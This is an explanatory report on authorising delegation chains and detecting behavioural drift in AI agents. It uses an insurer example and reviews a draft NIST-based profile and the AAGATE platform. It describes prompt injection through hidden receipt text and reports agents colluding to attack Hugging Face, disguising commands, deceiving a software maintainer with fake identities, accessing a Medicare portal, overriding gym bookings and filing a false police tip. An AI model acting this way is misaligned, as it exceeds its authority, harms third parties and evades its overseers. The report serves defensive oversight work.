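# Monitoring delegated authority and behavioural drift in AI agents

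## What delegation chains and behavioural drift are

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little human supervision. An agent often hands parts of its job to other agents, each of which needs some of the authority that a person gave to the first. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain. An organisation that relies on one needs to know that every action at the end of the chain traces back to something a person allowed. It also needs to know that agents which behaved acceptably when it approved them still do so months later. Behavioural drift is a change away from that approved behaviour.

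### Agents, tool calls and sub-agents

US federal bodies now often call AI agents "SI agents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 prescribed for federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. The model cannot make a payment on its own. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of its "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) describes an agent as the model together with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. A developer gives the model a description of each tool, such as a database query or a bank's payment interface.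 To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names it and fills in the details. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

Such a request is a tool call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool call as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. Opening a customer's file is therefore a tool call and needs permission, just as paying a bill does. They argue that an organisation should decide whether to permit each action when it is requested, because a broad credential issued at the start covers actions that nobody had in mind.

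An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Some orchestrators also create new sub-agents while they run. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that delegating a task also transfers authority and responsibility for the outcome. They also warn that as a chain from A to B to C grows longer, a small misreading at the start can reach the last agent unchallenged, because each agent carries out whatever does not trigger a safety filter.

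Suppose a claims manager at a travel insurer lets an orchestrator agent settle claims of up to €500 each and €20,000 a day, until 18:00. The orchestrator uses a document-reading agent to extract dates, names and amounts from receipts, and a payment agent to send the money. Together they handle 200 claims a day, and the orchestrator refers 10% of them, about 20, to a human. If the agents paid all of the other 180, the daily limit would allow an average of €111 per claim, so the arrangement suits small claims, such as those for delayed luggage, better than large ones, such as hospital bills.

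### Authority and capability

An AI agent may be able to do things it isn't authorised to do. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do that. This is a single anecdote, but in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo also warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a weakness or pick up a forgotten credential to get past them.

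In practice, the permissions that computer systems enforce sit in between, and they are often wider than anything a person meant to allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover both. The insurer could have the same problem if the bank's interface accepts transfers of any size. The payment agent could then send €50,000, because the manager's limit is only written in the orchestrator's instructions unless some software refuses payments above it.

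Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who the caller is, from authorization, the decision whether that caller may take this particular action for this person and this task. The bank may recognise the insurer's payment agent and still not know whether the claims manager allowed the transfer.

### Scope, tokens and attenuation

The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, in this case the claims manager. Surapani and colleagues use the word more widely, for every party in the chain, including agents. The principal grants a scope, which defines which actions are allowed, on which data, up to what amount and until when. The delegation chain runs from the principal's grant through the orchestrator to the agent that acts.

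The grant of authority has to take a form that a program can check, because software cannot read a manager's intentions. It is usually a token, a credential that a program presents to show what it may do. The receiving system verifies the token by checking a digital signature or asking a server. Token formats differ in the protection they give. Many are "bearer" tokens, and NIST notes that any person or program that gets hold of one can present it.

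Attenuation is the rule that each step of the chain may pass on the same scope or less, never more. If S₀ is the scope of the manager's grant to the orchestrator and S₁ the scope that the orchestrator passes to a sub-agent, then S₁ must lie within S₀, and anything the sub-agent passes on must lie within S₁:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

The document-reading agent only needs to read the day's claim files. The payment agent needs to send up to €500 on a claim that the orchestrator has approved, but it doesn't need access to medical certificates.

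This comparison does not catch excessive totals. If the orchestrator started two payment agents and gave each of them its full daily limit of €20,000, neither grant would exceed the orchestrator's own, but together the agents could pay out €40,000 in a day. The limit has to be split among the agents, or their combined payments have to be counted in one place.

The insurer also approves a planned topology, a map of which agents may delegate to which and how deep the chain may go. Here the orchestrator may delegate to its two sub-agents, which may not delegate further. The chain has integrity if every action traces to a valid grant and no agent holds more authority than it was given.

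### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within its scope and still use its rights for the wrong person. Programmers encountered this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine executes, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

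Every part had worked as its makers intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two.

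In Hardy's preferred remedy, the user hands the compiler an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such object to hand over. Security engineers call this object a "capability", a confusing term because it refers to a kind of permission rather than to what a program is able to do.

The insurer's orchestrator is in much the same position as that compiler, and arguably a worse one. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as text in the same context, so it can follow a line in a document as if it were an instruction. Planting such a line is called prompt injection. For example, a traveller could upload a receipt with a sentence in white type ordering a payment of €480 to some other account. If the document-reading agent passes the sentence on and the orchestrator acts on it, the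 payment agent sends the money on the claims manager's authority. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because the system acts on content that has no authority of its own, using the authority of the human at the top. The scope limits how much can be lost, but it doesn't prevent this payment because €480 is below the limit.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a larger, hypothetical case. A company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because each entry carries the name of a trusted agent.

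### Behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed agent behaves, compared with how it behaved when the organisation approved it. The recorded behaviour used for comparison is the baseline, and the records that software collects while the agent runs are telemetry. Suppose the insurer approved its orchestrator at a referral rate of 10%, and four months later the rate has settled at 4%, although the mix of claims is much the same. This change counts as drift whether it comes from the model, its tools or its instructions.

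Official usage is less settled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to watch for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before the agent acts. This check is narrower because it covers only the agent's objectives. It would miss an orchestrator that made fewer and fewer referrals while its stated goal stayed the same.

A single mistake is not drift, because some variation in an agent's behaviour is normal. Agents can act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because text generation involves chance. If each of the insurer's 200 claims independently had a 10% chance of referral, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 4. It would fall between 16 and 24 on roughly seven days in ten, and a day with 13 or fewer would occur about once a month. One such day would give the claims manager very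 little evidence of drift, but a month of them would suggest that the agent's behaviour had changed.

Takeover by an attacker is also a separate problem from drift. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define an "SI control incident" by significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed. Under this definition, an agent that obeys a prompt injection has followed an instruction. The insurer would respond to a hijacking by looking for an intruder, and to drift by reconsidering its approval. The two are harder to distinguish from telemetry, because a hijacked agent also departs from its baseline and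 may set off the same alarm.

Comparing an agent with its baseline cannot reveal misbehaviour that was present from the first day. If the orchestrator has always accepted receipts without a date, the baseline includes that fault. Testing before approval might reveal it, although the Five Eyes agencies caution that agents may behave differently under evaluation. If the baseline was recorded during testing, the insurer may mistake this difference for a change in the agent soon after launch. A baseline recorded in real operation avoids this confusion but includes any faults the agent already has.

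### Why an organisation needs both checks

The insurer uses a chain check to find out whether someone with the right to allow an action did allow it, and drift monitoring to find out whether the behaviour it authorised still matches what it approved. An agent can pass either check and fail the other.

If the referral rate falls from 10% to 2%, sixteen more claims a day go through without human review. Every payment can still be under €500, within the daily total and backed by a valid token, in which case a chain check finds nothing wrong. If instead an agent outside the planned topology obtains a copy of the payment agent's token and sends one transfer of €480, drift monitoring would very probably miss it, because one payment among 180 hardly moves an average. A check that traces the transfer back to its grant has a chance of catching it.

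Delegation and behavioural drift also depend on each other. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities evolve while its trust and authorization levels stay the same. A grant that was reasonable for last year's agent may be too generous for this year's, even if nobody has changed it. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece on government systems, recommends that operators cut or revoke an agent's privileges if its behaviour changes materially. To do that, an operator must know which grants the agent holds.

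### The NIST framework and its profiles

Much of the published guidance on these checks builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary document for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm. Measure covers tracking and testing, which NIST says should take place both before deployment and regularly in operation. Manage covers deciding which risks to act on and acting on them. NIST does not intend the actions under these functions as a checklist, and they are too general to settle many of the details for an insurer with a payment agent. A use-case profile can supply those details. The online edition, NIST's *AI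 Risk Management Framework*, describes such a profile as an implementation of the functions for a specific setting or application, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Under Measure, a profile for AI agents could include recording the insurer's orchestrator's referral rate at approval and comparing later rates with it.

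## Failures that chain checks and drift monitoring should catch

Four incidents from 2026 show which failures a chain check or a drift alarm might catch. In three, agents being tested or used internally at an AI developer acted against outside organisations while some of the usual safeguards were switched off. The fourth involved a member of the public and a booking assistant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

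In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent had a practice target in an isolated environment. The agents shared one credential for an internal software repository so they could install packages. They had no permission to contact each other or to attack anything outside the test.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained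 credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, some internal data and four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Because of an error in the test, many of the agents had tasks with no solution.

The agents also built a delegation chain of their own. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this one. It acted as an orchestrator, but no person had granted it any authority to pass down.

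OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the repository offline and removed the shared credential from new work. Its incident leaders did not yet understand why the messages mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

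The agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. On 19 July there was an alert about OpenAI's internal systems, and the next day OpenAI's staff connected it to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face.

Only OpenAI has described the early warnings, because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and they had so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

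### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set seven models a security challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

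On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

It is harder to say what AISI had authorised. The agents were free to use the internet, and nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people there. AISI writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed such an instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

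### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had needed no account or password, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

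The Australian government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, whose security team had documented it by 12 August during a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

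According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it gave notice late because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

### The gym booking

The smallest of the four incidents is the closest to everyday use. In a notice published on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), citing ABC News, reports that an AI assistant asked to book gym classes changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user got the result they had asked for but had not explicitly approved either action.

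An agent can achieve its literal objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. ASD calls this "specification gaming", and the Five Eyes guidance also includes the risk. If the day's €20,000 were nearly spent, the insurer's payment agent might cancel another traveller's approved payment to make room for the claim it was working on.

### Detection and notification delays

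*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) gives figures of 72 days, 84 days and about four months for how long such incidents stayed undetected or unreported. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, so the figures need checking against more direct accounts.

The 72-day gap comes from a fifth incident, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police statement. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October, after 81 days. The police website had filtered the tip out as spam, so it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly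 murder* quotes Anthropic's report, which says the model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out filling in forms.

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the Medicare intrusion. The figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date of the intrusion in San Francisco, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. In eastern Australia, the intrusion took place between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, and the email arrived early on 10 September. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion internally, and at least 29 more passed before it sent the email.

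Parnes attributes the delay of about four months to Google, but there is no statement from Google to compare this figure with, so it deserves little weight. A better documented case of similar length comes from Anthropic, which found in a review of old test records that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The earliest incident dates to April and the review began on 23 July, so that incident went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

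Detection delay normally means the time between a change in an agent's behaviour and the alarm. Nobody has identified a moment of change in these incidents, so the table measures the delay from the first known action against an outside party.

| Incident | Time until the operator noticed | Time until the operator told the affected party |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 9 days |
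| AISI test runs (from 25 July) | Up to 3 days | No date published |
| Medicare portal (from 19 June, Australian time) | Up to 54 days | 83 days |
| Gym booking | No dates published | No dates published |
| Philadelphia police tip (from 18 July) | 72 days | 81 days |

Alerts from live monitoring ended the two shortest delays. Reviews of old records uncovered the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's April incident, both after many weeks. Live monitoring did not guarantee a prompt response, however, since OpenAI had received an alert about the same kind of test 22 days before the one that made it stop.

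Manifold Security, another vendor, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to public disclosure. This figure doesn't measure the time to detection or notification, and the ledger omits incidents that are still unnoticed or undisclosed. Operators could therefore typically take longer to find out than the published cases suggest.

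A delay as long as OpenAI's 54 days would span 9,720 of the insurer's payments, at 180 a day. The daily limit would cap their total at €1.08 million if software enforced it.

### Which control would have caught each incident

| Incident | Chain check | Drift alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, if each agent had its own credential | Possibly, with a baseline from before May |
| AISI test runs | Only with a narrower written scope | Unlikely, without a baseline for the test |
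| Medicare portal | Only if OpenAI checked each request against the task | No |
| Gym booking | Yes, if the gym's system checked whose booking it was | No |

In the attack on Hugging Face, agents that should have had no contact were assigning each other work, which clearly broke the planned topology. Yet a check that only looked for a valid credential would have passed the early messages because, according to OpenAI, the agents built their first message board with the shared credential, without exploiting any weakness. With a separate credential for each agent, OpenAI could have seen which agent was writing and refused it. The check would also need records that the agents could not alter. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was really running, though always on a small scale.

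A drift alarm might have worked here too. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, which would stand out against a baseline of agents working alone. But agents had been leaving each other notes since May, so a baseline recorded in June could have included those notes as normal behaviour.

In AISI's tests, the agents had permission to use the whole internet, so a check on network access would have found nothing wrong. If a written scope had named the permitted sites and ruled out contact with strangers, a chain check could have compared the agents' actions with it. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block actions while a test runs. The alert that ended the incident resembled a drift alarm, but it detected unusual network traffic rather than a change from the agents' approved behaviour.

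The Medicare portal required no login, so there was no token to trace back to a grant. OpenAI could only have caught the intrusion on its own side, by checking whether each request fitted a task about medical spending. Drift monitoring based on averages could not have detected one run among billions. The gym assistant's removal of another customer was also a single event, but a check by the booking system would have been enough to catch it, because the user had no authority over another customer's place and so could not delegate any to the assistant.

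### Excess capability or drift

These agents may not have changed at all, but only been able to do more than anyone had authorised. Bhushan (2026) makes a related distinction in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. He calls the Hugging Face attack a "containment failure", because the agents defeated security controls to gain access, and the AISI case an "authority failure", because the agents misused access they already had. The two categories overlap more than he suggests, since the Hugging Face agents began by misusing a credential that OpenAI had given them, and one of AISI's agents got around network restrictions on an outside platform.

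In a broad sense, capability exceeded authority in all four cases. This is true of any unauthorised action, so it is little evidence of whether drift was also involved. The evidence against drift is strongest for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around their restrictions during training on 8 May, two months before the attack. For the other three incidents, nobody has published a baseline that would show whether the agents' behaviour had drifted.

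Even the Hugging Face case is ambiguous. OpenAI had trained the main model behind the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so the model may have learned some of the behaviour then. An organisation that had approved an earlier version and received this one as an update would have seen a change from its baseline, which is drift.

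AISI's results suggest a similar problem with new models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These counts are poor estimates of how often each model tends to go out of scope, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused what earlier ones had left. Still, an insurer that replaced the model behind its orchestrator without renewing its approval would repeat AISI's mistake of applying an old judgement to a more capable model.

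Impossible tasks may also provoke this behaviour. Many of the Hugging Face agents had unsolvable tasks, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. However, AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. If impossible tasks do provoke it, the insurer's orchestrator could match its baseline for months and then misbehave on the first claim it cannot settle properly. This would look like drift on a chart, although the agent would not have changed since its approval.

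Nobody yet knows how often these failures happen in ordinary deployments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and OpenAI claims its production safeguards would have detected the attack. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and it could not establish to what extent its agents had mistaken the live internet for part of the exercise. National Law Review notes that deployers can also apply the US agencies' October incident practices, but these too were written mainly for training and testing. Of the four cases, only the gym booking comes from everyday use, and ASD's account of it rests on a single news report. None of the four involved a formal chain of grants like the insurer's, so they provide no evidence of how often such chains fail.

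## The Cloud Security Alliance's draft profile, clause by clause

The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry body that publishes guidance on securing cloud services and AI. Its draft profile of 27 March 2026 adapts NIST's framework to AI agents, and its requirements cover delegation chain integrity and behavioural drift.

### Who stands behind the draft

The profile is a draft from the Alliance's research site, not a NIST document. Related papers on the site are labelled as AI-assisted and unofficial, so an organisation should ask the Alliance who wrote and reviewed the profile before citing it in a contract or an audit. Until then, it is safer to treat the clauses as proposals than as an industry standard.

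NIST's rules don't prevent a private body from writing a profile. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* prescribes no template and allows "cross-sectoral" profiles, which cover risks common to many industries. A profile for AI agents in general is cross-sectoral. NIST also describes a "Current Profile", which records how an organisation manages AI now, and a "Target Profile", which records the outcomes it wants. The insurer could use the Alliance's clauses as a draft Target Profile and list where its present arrangements fall short.

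According to *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 set objectives and requirements but no unified model for governing agents while they run, which leaves a gap for a document like the draft profile to fill. The paper has a stake in this claim because it proposes its own framework to fill the gap, but NIST's text supports the claim.

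### The four autonomy tiers

The draft sorts agents into four tiers by autonomy and attaches duties to each tier. The insurer would first have to decide whether to classify each agent separately or the chain as a whole. The payment agent has little autonomy, since it only pays claims that the orchestrator has approved. The orchestrator has much more, because it decides which claims to pay and which to refer. The payment agent acts on those decisions, so it makes sense to put the whole chain in the orchestrator's tier.

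The orchestrator falls somewhere in the middle of a scale that runs from agents needing approval for every action to agents with no fixed limits. Nobody reviews 180 of its 200 daily decisions before they take effect, but a person set the amounts, the deadline and the list of sub-agents. The other 20 claims go to a human, but this is a weak argument for a lower tier because the orchestrator chooses which claims to send.

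An agent's risk also depends on more than its autonomy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends monitoring more capable agents more intensively and taking into account where they operate. A tier based on autonomy alone would not change if the insurer switched its orchestrator to a more capable model, so the insurer could repeat AISI's mistake of relying on an old judgement. The insurer could record the model version and the daily sum at stake next to the tier, and reconsider the classification when either changes.

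### Oversight boundaries and accountability: AG-GV.2

AG-GV.2 covers oversight boundaries and an accountability register. An oversight boundary is the point at which an agent has to stop and leave the decision to a person. The limits in the claims manager's grant are examples. But the insurer has no clear boundary for referrals as long as the orchestrator decides for itself which claims look doubtful. An auditor can count the referrals but can't tell which other claims should have been referred. If a written rule required a referral for every receipt without a date, the auditor could check whether the orchestrator had followed it.

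The register would identify who is responsible for what. The claims manager granted the authority, but someone else may have chosen the language model, and a third team may run the connection to the bank. After a wrong payment, each could reasonably blame the others. NIST's framework already covers part of this. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, and Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk.

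The companion Playbook's guidance on NIST's *Manage* function also suggests documenting how authority passes between the people who design, deploy and monitor a system. For the insurer, that record would end with the claims manager. A useful register would continue through the orchestrator to the payment agent and name a person responsible for each.

### An inventory of short-lived agents: AG-GV.3

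Under Govern 1.6, organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems. AG-GV.3 applies the idea to agents and includes sub-agents that exist only briefly.

The insurer's planned topology has three agents, but if the orchestrator started a new document-reading agent for each claim and closed it afterwards, there would be 200 of them a day, or 73,000 a year. A monthly inventory would list only those running at the time. The insurer would need the software that starts each agent to create an inventory entry immediately and record which agent requested the new one, what scope it received, and when it started and stopped.

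These entries must also outlast the agents. OpenAI and Anthropic found some of their incidents only by reviewing old records, weeks or months afterwards. If the insurer discovered in October that someone had received a false payment in July, it would need to identify an agent that had existed for perhaps a minute.

### Telemetry and chain monitoring: AG-MS.1 and AG-MS.3

AG-MS.1 covers telemetry on agent behaviour. It builds on NIST's Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring the behaviour of an AI system and its components in production. Separate records for each component matter more when the components are agents. If the document-reading agent began to misread dates, the payment agent would keep sending ordinary amounts to ordinary accounts, and its telemetry would look normal.

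Besides the referral rate, the insurer could track the share of fields the document-reading agent leaves blank and the number of transfers the bank refuses. For each measure, it would record the value at approval, the date and the model version.

AG-MS.3 covers the delegation chain. The insurer would keep the approved topology and, for every payment, the records that connect the transfer to the orchestrator's approval and the manager's grant. The two clauses need different amounts of data. A random sample of claims is often enough to estimate a referral rate, but if the insurer checked a random tenth of its 180 daily payments, it would miss a single unauthorised transfer nine times out of ten.

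### From drift to remedy: AG-MG.2

AG-MG.2 moves from detecting drift to remedying it. The insurer's file would have to record who receives the alarm, who may suspend the orchestrator, and what happens to the claims that are waiting. If the insurer stopped the orchestrator at midday, staff who normally review 20 claims would have to handle the roughly 100 still due that day. Under NIST's Manage 2.1, organisations consider the resources they need to manage a risk, along with workable alternatives that don't use AI. For the insurer, this could mean keeping enough trained staff to run a reduced manual service.

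NIST's Manage function already covers much of the process of detecting and remedying drift, so the draft goes too far when it says the function has no direct analogue for this. Under Manage 2.2, the Playbook uses "drift" for changes in a system's performance and trustworthiness after deployment, and recommends regular monitoring so that organisations can detect and respond to them. Manage 2.4 covers mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use.

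The draft still has a point about agents. The Playbook's suggested actions under Manage 2.2 include collecting feedback from users and limiting a system's outputs with business rules, but they don't cover authority that an agent has already passed to others. If the insurer suspended its orchestrator but left the payment agent's token valid, part of the chain would still work.

### Missing thresholds and evidence

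The draft sets no thresholds. One insurer could set its alarm to go off when the referral rate falls below 9% and another when it falls below 2%, and both could claim to monitor drift. If the rate fell to 4%, only the first insurer would be alerted. A general profile can hardly prescribe one figure for both travel claims and software maintenance, and NIST itself favours outcomes over prescriptions. But a profile could require an organisation to justify its threshold, for instance by estimating how many false alarms it would cause and how long a real change would go unnoticed.

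*AI Security Priorities* argues that a risk framework for agents must turn general principles into enforceable technical and organisational mechanisms if it is to be implementable and auditable. It also recommends building on established standards and setting explicit limits on autonomy and authority. The draft follows both recommendations reasonably well, since it builds on NIST's framework and includes oversight boundaries. Its drift clauses are harder to enforce, because an auditor can confirm that an alarm exists but has no basis in the draft for calling it too weak.

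The draft also has no method for distinguishing drift from legitimate adaptation. For example, an airline strike might produce hundreds of simple delay claims, and the referral rate might fall to 5% because a smaller share of claims is doubtful. The orchestrator would still be doing what the insurer approved. Or the claims manager might tell it to stop referring claims that lack a boarding pass. Its behaviour would then change, but on the instructions of someone entitled to give them. A log of instructions, software updates and changes in the mix of claims would help to explain both cases. It would not settle a harder case, in which the orchestrator stops referring a type of claim because reviewers have always approved it, a change that may be sensible but that nobody authorised.

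The draft also presents no evidence that its telemetry measures predict harm. The same fall in the referral rate could be harmless or lose the insurer money. If the rate fell from 10% to 4%, twelve more claims a day would go through without review. If all twelve were sound, the insurer would lose nothing and save its staff some work. If three were false, averaging €111 each, it would lose about €333 a day.

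To investigate this, the insurer could have staff review a random sample of paid claims every month and check whether errors rise when the referral rate falls. NIST's Measure 2.13 covers this kind of testing of an organisation's own metrics, and under Measure 1.1 organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Without such a test, an insurer that adopts the draft's measures will know that its agents have changed, but not whether the change is a problem.

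### AAGATE as the recommended means of compliance

The draft recommends an architecture called AAGATE as the way to comply. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an open-source governance platform for agents. It runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines.

The Alliance's recommendation of AAGATE isn't independent. AAGATE's eleven authors list other affiliations, but the lead author is also a research fellow at the Alliance. The design uses the Alliance's methods for modelling threats and attacking agents in tests, and in December 2025 the Alliance published a post in which Huang and colleagues promoted it.

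Suppose the insurer installed AAGATE and its payment agent requested a transfer of €480. The request would enter a queue, and the Tool-Gateway, the only component with a route to outside systems, would check it against lists of permitted actions and limits on their frequency. If the request passed, the gateway would execute it and store the request and response with a cryptographic hash, a short value that reveals later alterations. Another component, the Agent Name Service, registers each agent's identity and capabilities when it starts, which would give the insurer much of the inventory in AG-GV.3. Registration authenticates the agent but does not show who authorised the payment.

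To detect drift, AAGATE builds a behavioural profile of each agent and calculates an anomaly score with two techniques. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. A Markov chain estimates how likely each action is to follow the one before. If the payment agent normally looked up a claim before every transfer, a transfer without one would stand out.

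These techniques detect odd events better than slow changes. When the orchestrator pays a claim it would once have referred, the action looks like the 180 others it takes that day. The profile would reveal the change only if the insurer also fed it the referral rate over a longer period.

A separate monitor called Janus, which runs on a different model, checks high-risk agents' actions before they happen. If it detects drift, it raises a critical alert, and a "Governing-Orchestrator Agent" then cuts off the agent's outgoing traffic. Huang and colleagues call this a "millisecond kill-switch". Their paper includes screenshots of a prototype but no test results, so it doesn't show how fast the switch works, how often Janus raises false alarms or how long it takes to detect drift. They also promise that every action will be reversible. Cutting off the payment agent would prevent its next transfer,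 but it wouldn't bring back money that had already left the bank.

The AAGATE paper gives two examples of how the system chooses a response. Each combines a conventional severity score for a software weakness with a score for risks specific to agents, both out of 10. Misuse of a tool by a high-risk agent scores 9.4 and 8.5, for a combined 8.7, and AAGATE quarantines the agent and revokes its credentials. A supply chain anomaly scores 9.3 and 1.0, for a combined 5.0, and leads to tracking, a patch and a message to the owner. The conventional scores are almost equal, so the agent-specific score accounts for nearly all of the difference. Neither example shows how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger an alarm. The paper makes the team that attacks the system in tests responsible for calibrating drift signals, under the security team's authority, but does not specify the values.

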